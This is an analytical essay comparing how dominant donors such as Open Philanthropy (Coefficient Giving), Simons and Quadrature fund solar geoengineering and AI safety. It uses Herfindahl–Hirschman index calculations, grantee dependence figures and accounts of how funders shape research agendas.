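# Dominant donors in solar geoengineering and AI safety: what the comparison shows

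## The two fields and the donors who built them

Solar geoengineering is a family of proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space. It is usually abbreviated SRM, from solar radiation management, one of its other names. AI safety is technical research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The two fields share almost no science, but a few wealthy donors supplied much of the money behind each field's growth, and one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has funded work in both.

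### Solar geoengineering and the reluctance to pay for it

The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as volcanoes already do. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its aerosols lowered the next year's average global temperature by about 0.5°C, according to Open Philanthropy's *Geoengineering Research* (2013). Other ideas include brightening clouds with saltwater spray and placing mirrors in space. None of these methods removes carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep acidifying, and if injection stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise far faster than they do under climate change itself. Some models suggest that injection could bring drought to some regions, and nobody has settled who would have the right to choose the temperature.

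Those dangers partly explain why governments have been cautious. Another worry, called moral hazard, is that people who believe the planet can be cooled quickly will do less to cut emissions. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, call it a primary reason for the long taboo on research. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen challenged the taboo in a 2006 editorial, where he described attempts to lower emissions as "grossly unsuccessful" and called for research to go ahead. Three years later the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, also recommended research, provided that cooling never replaced emission cuts.

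British research councils then funded the SPICE project, which included an outdoor test of a balloon and hose that would have released a small amount of water. Campaign groups attacked the test, and the project's leader cancelled it, partly because of a patent involving a team member. Sponsors also withdrew proposals at the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024, though these asked for little more than a compilation of existing knowledge.

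Public funding was therefore small. US federal agencies spent $949,000 on SRM research across the fiscal years 2009 and 2010, according to a Government Accountability Office figure cited by Open Philanthropy. SRM360, an information service that tracks the field's funding, finds that governments provided most of the money in the 2010s and that philanthropies have contributed more since 2020. Harvard's Salata Institute (2024) estimates that public and private funding were roughly equal from 2008 to 2021, and adds that no country had set up a national research programme. Governments thus shared the funding with donors, but they paid for scattered projects and left it to others to build a field.

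Some critics think the reluctance was right. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) argues that no outdoor experiment short of full deployment can give complete answers, and that political actors can use such experiments to win support for a technical fix. If that is correct, a donor who makes up for missing public money does harm even if its grants are careful.

### The geoengineering donors

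Bill Gates was an early donor to geoengineering research, putting in $4.5 million of his own money from 2007, as Popular Science's *Bill Gates's Hidden Dreams of Geoengineering Revealed* (2010) recounts. Ken Caldeira and David Keith, two scientists who advised him on energy and climate, were in charge of distributing the money. It paid for conferences, aeronautics research and an inventor's work on cloud-spraying equipment. It also supported students and scientists who worked for Caldeira and Keith, according to Discover's *With $4.5M of Pocket Change, Bill Gates Funds Geoengineering Research*. Gates's advisers were therefore also his grantees, which is hard to avoid when a field has so few experts.

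Keith later helped found Harvard's Solar Geoengineering Research Program, which opened in April 2017 with money from Gates, the Hewlett and Sloan foundations and Open Philanthropy. Ramachandran reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that it had raised $7.3 million by then and hoped for $20 million. Harvard scientists also planned SCoPEx, which would have been the first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection. Jinnah and Dove write that the project ended in March 2024 after difficulties with public engagement and several technical problems.

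Two foundations with fortunes made in finance then gave larger sums. The Simons Foundation, the charity of the hedge-fund billionaire Jim Simons and his wife Marilyn, mainly funds mathematics and basic science. In June 2024 the Simons Foundation (2024) announced its first 14 SRM projects, with up to $10 million a year for five years. One team is measuring the optical properties of calcite and aluminium oxide, two candidate particles. The foundation says on its *Solar Radiation Management* page that it funds this work because too little is known about these methods for anyone to make an informed decision.

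The founders of the investment firm Quadrature Capital set up the Quadrature Climate Foundation in 2019. The foundation gave the University of Chicago $5 million over three years to study whether sulphate injection is practical in scientific, engineering and economic terms. Its chief science officer, Greg De Temmerman, told MIT Technology Review that the foundation planned to spend $40 million on solar geoengineering over three years and hoped to "unlock some public money at some point".

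Some participants in this shift did not want donors to lead it. The Environmental Defense Fund, a large American environmental group, held a private meeting of about 30 scientists, environmentalists and funders in San Francisco to prepare for the new money. Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Looks to Silicon Valley for New Wave of Funding* reports that many of them would have preferred a federal scientific body to write the rules for research. No such body had done so, and foundations were entering the field anyway.

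### AI safety

AI safety has a shorter public history. Its concerns include systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, and systems that help people carry out cyberattacks or design a deadly pathogen. Open Philanthropy first funded the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released. The field was small then, and "the risks felt speculative to most people", as Cari Tuna, who co-founded the grantmaker, recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

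By November 2025 Open Philanthropy had given more than $580 million to build a field of researchers, the Associated Press reported in *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*, published in The Independent. Some of the money funds tests of what the most advanced AI systems can do, journalism about them, technical safeguards, and think tanks that work on policy. The rest, as Tuna describes it, trains and supports people for careers in government, universities and civil society. Fellowships are a standard way to do this. Governments have also set up their own bodies, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2023 and tests advanced models.

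It is debatable how much of this growth the donor caused. Coefficient Giving (2025) claims to have "jumpstarted" the field, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has written that policymakers "would have been slower to act" without its grantees. In both cases the funder is judging its own grants. Tuna's recollection implies that some field existed before the first grant, and ChatGPT's public success would have drawn people and politicians to the subject whoever funded it.

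Most questions about donors concern the independent AI safety field, meaning the people and organisations that do AI safety work outside the companies building frontier AI. But Open Philanthropy, the field's largest early backer, also helped to finance a laboratory that became one of those companies. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit and later the developer of ChatGPT.

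### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. In 2010 Tuna left her job as a journalist to work out how to give most of the fortune away. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, and they turned to GiveWell for research. GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence of results, and its partnership with Good Ventures grew into Open Philanthropy.

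GiveWell and Coefficient Giving separated in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). They now have separate budgets and boards, though Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's running costs at 20 per cent of the total. This limits GiveWell's grantee dependence, the share of an organisation's budget that it would lose if one funder left.

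Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts), and tractability (how much progress additional money could bring). A funder that looks for neglected causes will tend to become dominant in them if it stays and spends heavily. Some of the concentration that critics observe therefore results from how the donor picked its fields, and does not necessarily mean that it pushed other funders out.

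When it took its new name, Coefficient Giving turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. It says it directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and Tuna puts the figure for 2025 at over $200 million. According to The Independent, most of the outside money had gone to global health, so these totals do not yet show that AI safety has gained a broader base of donors.

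### The 2013 inquiry into geoengineering

Open Philanthropy studied geoengineering closely before it made its first AI grants. Staff began in mid-2012 by reading articles and talking with senior scholars, returned to the subject in 2013, and attended part of a summer school at Harvard that August. Karnofsky (2013) summarized the results in *Geoengineering Research*, a post on the blog of GiveWell, which he had co-founded.

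The staff could find only about $11 million a year in funding for solar geoengineering worldwide, though they thought the true figure was probably higher. That was very little for a possible defence against climate catastrophe. Research could also be worthwhile whatever it found, because policymakers facing an emergency would need to know whether the method would work or do more harm than good before anyone tried it.

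But the grants could also do damage, by making SRM look like a more viable option and weakening the will to cut emissions. Several experts the staff consulted were ambivalent about a new funder for these reasons, and Karnofsky wrote that he and his colleagues were "extremely wary" of entering a field where insiders felt that way. Few projects were ready for funding, so a donor would have to build the field by organising meetings and persuading people to enter it, and make contested judgements along the way. Karnofsky thought this needed at least one full-time specialist. He paused the inquiry without recommending any grants.

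### The grants that followed

In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative (SRMGI), which runs workshops on SRM in developing countries and takes no position for or against the technology. In *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative — General Support*, Open Philanthropy's staff explain that geoengineering ranked fairly high among the global catastrophic risks they wanted to work on when they made the grant, but that they had since decided to concentrate on biosecurity and advanced AI. They also concede that governance work might build more support for SRM than the technology deserves, and that a grant in such a controversial field could damage the donor's reputation.

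From then on geoengineering was a side interest, but the grants continued and some of them grew:

- A grant of $76,234 paid for a meeting of academics on governance, as Open Philanthropy's *American University — Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment* records. The page describes the subject as an interest outside the donor's primary focus areas.
- In March 2017 the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) received $776,095 for research and meetings under Professor Edward Parson, listed in Open Philanthropy's *UCLA — Climate Engineering Governance* (2017).
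- Harvard's programme received $2.5 million over five years. Open Philanthropy (2017) put an 80 per cent chance on considering the grant a success in ten years, while admitting that Harvard might have found enough money anyway.
- SRMGI received another $2 million in September 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative — General Support (2017)*. It opened a research fund for scientists in developing countries the next year.
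- In November 2021 the same organisation, by then on its way to a new name, the Degrees Initiative, received $7 million over three years for general support. This is the largest of these grants, and Open Philanthropy's *The Degrees Initiative — General Support (2021)* still describes the governance of SRM as a field that philanthropists and governments largely neglect.
- American University received $200,000 in September 2022 to start an initiative under Shuchi Talati, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *American University — Solar Geoengineering Initiative*.

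Much of this money went to governance and to researchers in poorer countries. Less went to the technology, though the Harvard grant included laboratory work and instruments for flight experiments. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) ranks Coefficient Giving seventh among all funders by total funding, well behind Simons and Quadrature.

Parson's work connects the two fields directly. Two months after his geoengineering grant, Open Philanthropy gave UCLA $1,536,222 for work on AI governance, which he was to lead with a colleague, Richard Re. *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes a plan much like the earlier one, to hire fellows for three years, publish papers and hold meetings. The AI grant was about twice as large.

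### When a lesson carries over

Open Philanthropy weighed geoengineering against AI in 2015 to decide where its own money would do the most good. This comparison concerns a different question, how a dominant donor affects a field. Two cases cannot establish a general law about that, but they can support a narrower inference that a lesson from geoengineering applies to AI safety only if the mechanism that produced it is also at work there.

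Suppose some geoengineering researchers keep quiet about a funder's mistakes because nobody else would pay for their work. AI safety researchers are likely to do the same if they also have no other funder or employer to turn to. Researchers whom an AI company would quickly hire depend less on the funder, though they may have other reasons to keep quiet.

Donors may gain influence because public money is scarce, which leaves researchers dependent on private giving, or because there are few donors, which gives each one more weight. These conditions can occur separately. At the time of the 2013 inquiry, funding for solar geoengineering was very low but, as Karnofsky noted, came from an assortment of sources, so scarcity alone had not produced a dominant donor.

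Open Philanthropy has funded both fields, so some similarities between them may come from its habits rather than from concentrated funding in general. The pair of fellowships at UCLA is an obvious example. Open Philanthropy was an early and very large backer of AI safety, but other donors now give far more to geoengineering. Claims about effects that depend on the size of one donor therefore also need evidence from Simons and Quadrature.

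The suspected difference between the fields is the role of industry. Tuna argues that AI safety needs philanthropy because companies and investors have "extremely strong commercial incentives" to make AI more capable and, in her view, no comparable incentive to make it safe. Solar geoengineering developed with hardly any money from people who expected a return from the technology. This has begun to change, as investors have put $75 million into one company, Stardust Solutions, by SRM360's count. But AI companies already sell their technology to a mass market and employ their own safety researchers, and some of their shareholders also donate to the independent field. Lessons from solar geoengineering may therefore not apply to AI safety if they depend on researchers having no other employer or source of funding.

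## Measuring how concentrated the funding is

Funding concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few sources. A donor can supply most of a field's money without controlling any one organisation's budget, and a grantee can depend on a small donor to stay open. Concentration across the field therefore doesn't show how much each grantee depends on a single donor.

### Three measures

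The largest funder's share is the money it gives divided by the field's total funding. This is simple to calculate but doesn't show who provides the rest. A donor that provides 40 per cent of a field's funding has less power if a rival provides another 40 per cent than if hundreds of small donors provide the rest.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how few firms control a market, takes in every funder. Each funder's contribution becomes a percentage of the total, and the index is the sum of the squared percentages:

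HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's percentage share and n is the number of funders. A field with one funder scores 100², or 10,000, and a field with ten equal funders scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring the shares gives the large funders most of the weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score, so a score of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal funders.

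Grantee dependence concerns one organisation's budget, not the whole field's, so it can be high even when the HHI is low. If ten equal donors each supported a different laboratory, the field's HHI would be only 1,000, but any laboratory would close if its donor withdrew.

### Solar geoengineering

SRM360 counts $267 million of funding for solar geoengineering through 2025. Philanthropies supplied 38 per cent, governments 33 per cent and commercial investors 29 per cent. Funders have publicly committed another $154 million for 2026 onwards. About two-thirds of that is philanthropic, and nearly all the rest comes from the British government.

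SRM360 ranks the ten largest funders by what they have spent and committed together. The investors in Stardust Solutions, a company developing stratospheric aerosol injection, come first with $75.0 million, and the British government is second with $64.2 million. The governments of the United States ($26.5 million), Australia ($22.6 million) and Germany ($10.1 million) are also on the list. The other five are philanthropic, and the index for philanthropic money alone works out as follows:

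| Philanthropic funder | Spent and committed ($ million) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | 50.0 | 24.6% | 607 |
| Simons Foundation | 50.0 | 24.6% | 607 |
| Coefficient Giving | 16.7 | 8.2% | 68 |
| LAD Climate Fund | 10.1 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Bill Gates | 9.7 | 4.8% | 23 |
| All others | 66.5 | 32.8% | up to about 150 |
| Total | 203 | 100% | about 1,330 to 1,480 |

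The result is a range because the ranking lists only the top ten funders. None of the remaining philanthropic funders can have given more than Gates, so the squares of their shares add at most about 150 to the index, and almost nothing if there are very many of them. About seven funders giving equal amounts would produce the same index.

About half of this money has been committed but not yet spent. Through 2025, philanthropic spending totaled $102 million, including $20.6 million from Simons, $15.7 million from Coefficient Giving and $15.3 million from Quadrature. Counting only this spending, the index is between 800 and 1,300, so the pledges of the two large foundations are making the field more concentrated.

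Adding governments and companies lowers the index for spent and committed money to between 930 and 980 if Stardust's several investors are counted as one funder. SRM360's *What’s New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* attributes the first $15.0 million of Stardust's funding to one firm, Awz Ventures, and the other $60.0 million to a later fundraising round. If many small investors shared that round, the index could be as low as 630.

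SRM360 revised its data in November 2026. According to the notes to its *SRM Funding* (2026), it removed $9.1 million that had gone to a German research institute, because only a small fraction of the money concerned geoengineering. It also moved $3.7 million of philanthropic money from future commitments to the total through 2025. The changes lower that total to about $262 million and raise philanthropy's share to about 40 per cent. They raise the index for all funders by about 40 points but do not change the philanthropic index for spent and committed money.

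### Why the totals differ

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's report gives a total of $128 million for 2020 to 2025, much less than SRM360's $214 million for 2021 to 2025. Jared Sanborn and J. P. Sapinski, who wrote the report, stopped collecting data in September 2025, a month before Stardust announced its $60 million. They also counted only published amounts, which they found for 64 of the 185 grants and other payments they identified. The Simons Foundation names its grantees but not the size of each grant, so their total includes none of its grants. SRM360 also uses figures that organisations share with it privately. Where it knows a total but not how several funders split it, it divides the sum equally.

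The two counts also differ in which money they include and which year they assign it to. Sanborn and Sapinski object that SRM360 includes whole payments when solar geoengineering was only part of their purpose. SRM360 says it tries to isolate the relevant part, but the German money it removed in November had been included through this same error. The Böll total includes a $12.5 million British grant for re-freezing ice, while SRM360 leaves out sea-ice thickening. The Böll report also assigns Britain's new multi-year grants to 2025, whereas SRM360 puts much of that money in later years.

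Sanborn and Sapinski think the real total is at least three to four times what they could document, or $380 million or more. That looks too high, because SRM360 had private information and included all of Stardust's money, yet found far less over nearly the same period. Undisclosed grants could narrow the gap, but they would have to be very large.

Missing amounts distort measured concentration as well as the total. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, accounts for 44 per cent of the known funding in the Böll report. That share alone adds more than 1,900 points to the index. ARIA looks dominant partly because it publishes its grants and Simons does not.

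Estimates for earlier years are no firmer. The *Solar Geoengineering Scoping Study* (2024) puts global research funding at about $95 million for 2008 to 2021, but SRM360's figures imply only $53 million for everything before 2021. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. *Funding for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2018*, by Necheles, Burns and colleagues, notes that even defining a solar geoengineering project is not straightforward. Most of the people who compile these figures are also involved in the field. David Keith, who advised Gates on his grants, co-wrote the 2008 to 2018 paper with three others, and SRM360's board includes staff of two organisations whose funding it tracks.

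Gates, the most famous donor of those years, had a smaller share than his reputation suggests. He and his affiliated foundations provided 12 per cent of global research funding between 2008 and 2018, according to Talati, Buck and Kravitz (2025). A share of that size adds 144 points to the HHI. The German Environment Agency's *Factsheet SRM Research and Funding* describes private money as concentrated among a few actors, mainly in the United States. This is consistent with Gates's modest share of the total, because governments were paying for much of the research at the time. He now accounts for about 2 per cent of the money spent and committed.

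### AI safety

AI safety has no funding tracker as detailed as SRM360's. The best available list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a platform where anyone can propose a project for donors to fund. The November edition covers 13 funders, including Manifund itself. Manifund says the figures are often best guesses based on public information.

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors and directs their money. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to the field in 2025 but expects to become a major donor. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

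| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share squared | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 5,218 | 1,000 | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 112 | 200 | 117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 28 | 100 | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 29 |
| SFF | 35 | 38 | 64 | 12 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 11 | 138 | 13 |
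| Total | 566 | about 5,400 | 1,852 | about 3,300 |

Coefficient Giving's share is 72 per cent in 2025 and 54 per cent in 2026. The concentration index is equivalent to fewer than two equal funders in 2025 and about three in 2026. For philanthropic money in geoengineering, it is equivalent to seven equal funders.

By these figures, funding is much more concentrated in AI safety than in geoengineering, although critics usually present geoengineering as the field in which a few rich people have too much power. Talati and colleagues, for instance, fear that expertise in geoengineering will gather in a few elite institutions with connections to the funders. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures account for a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it asks other donors to correct its blind spots.

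### Checking the AI figures

The $1 billion entry for Coefficient Giving is too high for AI safety alone. Coefficient Giving expects to move around that much in 2026 across its whole global catastrophic risks division, which also works on biosecurity and pandemics. Its public database showed $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts as AI safety. Manifund also knows of three large grants missing from the database: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. Together these come to about $527 million. Using that figure instead of $1 billion lowers Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 to 38 per cent and the index to about 2,150. The year was not over, so the true index is probably between 2,150 and 3,300.

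The figure for 2025 is more reliable. It combines $324 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund with $85 million from a more general fund for catastrophic risks. Leaving out the general fund lowers the index from 5,400 to 4,800.

Other entries could move the result in either direction. Manifund's $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate that starts from more than $130 million of grants the foundation was finalising in June 2026. By November, the foundation had not published a list of those grants. If it gives only $130 million, the index for 2026 rises to 3,600. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected Longview's giving from the first half of the year, which works out at about $350 million and would lower the index to 3,000.

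The bulletin also lists the organisations that distributed the money, which did not always supply it. Dustin Moskovitz personally provided $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026 and about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process. Adding those sums to Coefficient Giving's total raises the 2026 index from 3,300 to about 3,500. Counting Longview's and Astralis's many donors separately would lower it by up to 150. Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants.

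Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give large amounts to AI safety, so it may also influence money that appears under other names. If those donors mostly follow its advice, the field is more concentrated than an index of grants can show.

### One year against many

The geoengineering figures cover almost two decades, while the AI figures each cover one year. Funding tends to look more concentrated in a single year, because one large award can dominate the total. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* allows a rough comparison for a single year. For 2025 it lists €62.5 million from ARIA, €50.4 million for Stardust, €11.6 million from Britain's Natural Environment Research Council and a little over €2 million from two other sources. The index for these sums is about 4,100, or 5,000 if the two British public funders count as one. Geoengineering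 funding looks nearly as concentrated as AI safety funding did in the same year.

This comparison overstates the similarity, because the 2025 list leaves out foundations and counts multi-year grants as if they were all for one year. It is still a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single year. The largest funders on the 2025 list are the British government and a company's investors, whereas the largest funder of AI safety is a philanthropic donor.

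The opposite test adds up AI safety money over many years. Besides Open Philanthropy's $580 million, Longview had directed about $89 million to AI risks by the end of 2025, and SFF had organised about $152 million of gifts, most but not all of them for AI. The index for these three is about 5,450. It would fall to the philanthropic figure for geoengineering only if other donors had given at least $750 million more in small amounts. Nothing in the bulletin suggests giving on that scale, so AI safety philanthropy appears more concentrated than geoengineering philanthropy over the long run too.

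### What to count as the whole field

Each share depends on the total used to calculate it, and even the total for philanthropy is uncertain. In its appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving estimated that donors gave $9–15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, before several of the largest donors increased their giving. If the true total for 2025 was $750 million, with small donors making up the difference, Coefficient Giving's share was 55 per cent and the index was about 3,100. The index would match geoengineering's only if the total reached nearly $1.1 billion.

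A wider denominator includes all independent work, whoever pays for it. This makes a large difference in geoengineering, because governments have supplied a third of the money. In AI safety the public contribution is harder to establish. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million (about $37 million), but some of that money comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

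Counting the whole Alignment Project as one extra funder would lower the 2025 index from 5,400 to 4,800. The full British contribution is larger, because the project is only one of the institute's activities. How far government money can reduce the index depends on how many governments provide it. If many governments and agencies together gave about $515 million in small amounts, AI safety's index would match geoengineering's philanthropic index. If one government gave all the government money, the index would fall no lower than about 3,500, which it would reach at roughly $300 million. Beyond that point, the government would become the dominant funder.

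The widest denominator also includes the safety research that AI companies do themselves. If, for illustration, five companies each spent $200 million a year on it, Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 would drop from 72 to 26 per cent, and the index would fall to about 1,500, close to the philanthropic figure for geoengineering. A modest change in what counts as safety research could therefore reverse the ranking of the two fields.

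Company budgets belong in the total if the question is who pays for technical safety research of any kind. They are of little use to someone who wants to investigate those companies or campaign for laws to restrain them, so the philanthropic total is more informative for that work. Geoengineering has a similar division. In the Böll report, private funders made 95 per cent of the payments to groups that raise awareness of the technology or advocate for it, and governments made less than 3 per cent. Governments put nearly all their grants into research, so the field's overall index does not show how much these groups rely on private donors.

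### Dependence among grantees

Coefficient Giving accounts for only 4 per cent of the geoengineering funding that SRM360 records, but it has been far more important to the Degrees Initiative. Among payments with known amounts, the Böll report lists $9.5 million to Degrees from Coefficient Giving under its old name, $5.4 million from Quadrature and $1.2 million from ARIA. Coefficient Giving provided 59 per cent of the total from these three donors. Its true share will be lower if Degrees had other donors, and because the payments cover a decade, they don't show how much of the budget depended on Coefficient Giving in any one year.

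BlueDot Impact is in a somewhat stronger position, although its field is more concentrated. Coefficient Giving gave it $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total, which puts the donor's share at 36 per cent or more. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its leading AI safety grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single source. A grantee that keeps to such a limit can accept more from Coefficient Giving only when others also give more, so one dollar from another donor can allow it to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

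These limits help only if other donors have money and the staff to spend it. The post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says most of the available capital is waiting on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects, and that a new grantmaker can expect to move more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* also identifies staff time as the main obstacle to growth. A grantee that loses Coefficient Giving's support may therefore struggle to replace it even when other donors have the money.

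Outsiders can rarely calculate a grantee's dependence exactly, because grantees do not always publish their budgets or know where their money originally came from. Talati and colleagues report that 27 cents of every dollar donated in the United States pass through donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend grants while remaining anonymous. If three of these funds support an organisation, the money may come from three donors or only one.

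## How a dominant donor shapes research, and the case for letting it

A donor can pay for research without changing it. If a foundation funds a laboratory that would otherwise have measured the same particles with a government grant, the laboratory studies the same thing, and the government can spend its money on something else. A donor has agenda influence when researchers take up questions they would otherwise have left alone, or drop questions they would have pursued. Funding bias occurs when a study reaches a different result, or its authors present the result differently, because of who paid.

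Suppose AI safety researchers spend 60 per cent of their time on one topic and would spend 35 per cent on it if the field's largest donor did not exist. The donor has then redirected a quarter of the field's time. An analyst can estimate the 60 per cent from grant lists and publications, but the 35 per cent is counterfactual, so an analyst can only approximate it by comparing funders, countries or periods.

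A donor can also mislead policymakers without biasing any study. If it pays for many studies of how well aerosols would cool the planet and few of how they would change monsoons, every paper may be accurate while the literature as a whole gives too favourable a picture of geoengineering.

There is little evidence in either field that funding has biased individual findings. The natural test would be to compare studies of the same question by who funded them, but the main accounts of donors in these fields don't do this. Some geoengineering donors have strong views. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the investor Chris Sacca, whose firm Lowercarbon Capital backs the research and advocacy group SilverLining, said in 2023 that humanity has "no opportunity for survival" unless it reflects sunlight. This view gives him a motive to prefer certain results, but it isn't evidence that he has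 obtained them.

In AI safety, a similar bias could arise without any pressure from a donor. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a team of researchers who warn that people worried about powerful AI may over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour in current systems. A donor could strengthen this tendency just by preferring to fund worried people.

### How a donor's preferences reach researchers

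A donor shapes research most directly through a call for proposals. The donor announces a topic, researchers design projects to fit it, and work on other topics has to wait unless researchers find money elsewhere. A donor can also let an intermediary choose what to fund. The Degrees Initiative, which Open Philanthropy and later Quadrature supported, runs a Modelling Fund for scientists in developing countries. Applicants have to propose modelling, so the fund's design determines their method.

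A dominant donor's refusal matters when nobody else will fund the work. In an online exchange in late 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team replied to complaints about what it would not support. The staff member wrote that it turned down the vast majority of opportunities and that most guesses about its reasons were wrong. Often it thought a project was worthwhile but better suited to another funder, and it referred such projects to other donors. Those donors had given tens of millions of dollars for work on catastrophic risks in the past year, though they declined most of its recommendations.

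The exchange also revealed that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. The staff member said that other donors had millions available for such work and that good projects were scarcer than money. A critic answered that the restriction discouraged people from starting these projects. Both could be right, because if people do not found organisations that they expect the dominant donor to reject, the donor will receive few proposals and conclude that few people want to do the work.

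Coefficient Giving has since claimed that it can typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If so, the limits on what Good Ventures will support keep it from funding some of the better projects.

Researchers also guess what a donor wants, and grant databases don't record this influence. One adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of their plans. Two early-career researchers whose paper criticised the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) wrote that they lost friends and collaborators in disputes over it, including one about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. They published anyway, and they describe fear of a refusal, which is weaker evidence than an actual refusal.

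Fear of a funder can also affect research inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". A researcher who leaves a donor for a company may therefore still have to worry about a funder's approval.

A donor who funds training programmes shapes research more slowly, but can affect the field long after the grant ends. MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, whose interests influence the newcomers' first projects and perhaps their careers. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* lists MATS among several training programmes the funder supports, and says their graduates have contributed to interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), evaluations and loss of control. MATS trains more than 100 people a year, and applications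 have risen about twentyfold in three years.

The donor's staff bring their own preferences to all of these decisions. Many people in AI safety philanthropy come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning. A critic who had run an advocacy group funded by AI safety donors searched LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker. The critic found six people with any experience of philanthropy outside effective altruism, and apparently none of them had evaluated grants in that work.

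The critic also estimated that research-minded staff outnumber political advocates four to one on the grantmaking teams, and that researchers outnumber advocates three to one in American AI governance. The similarity is suggestive, but it may simply reflect the field's researchers becoming its grantmakers. A disappointed grantee compiled the census, which predates Coefficient Giving's change of name and its recent hiring. It doesn't compare the decisions of grantmakers from different backgrounds, so it cannot show that outsiders would have chosen other projects.

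As a remedy, the critic proposes that funders publish their scoring criteria, as many traditional foundations do. This would reduce guesswork and expose favouritism. It might also strengthen funders' influence over the research agenda, because applicants who know the criteria will design their projects to meet them.

### Geoengineering: modelling, laboratories and outdoor tests

Sanborn and Sapinski sorted 78 research grants from 2020 to 2025 by method for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, using what funders had published about each project. About two-thirds of the grants were for modelling. Their figures for each funder give the following breakdown:

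| Funder | Modelling | Laboratory | Governance and ethics | Outdoor experiments | Outdoor monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA (Britain) | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Degrees Initiative | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Simons Foundation | 7 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| US agencies | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Natural Environment Research Council (Britain) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| European Union | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
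| Total | 50 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 78 |

Leaving ARIA aside, public funders made 16 of their 17 grants for modelling, while Simons, the largest private funder of individual projects, made only 7 of its 19 for modelling, so private money does not explain the preference. Modelling is an easy choice for any funder because climate models already exist and simulations don't provoke protests over releasing particles. The Degrees Initiative accounts for 40 per cent of the modelling grants, largely because of how it set up its fund.

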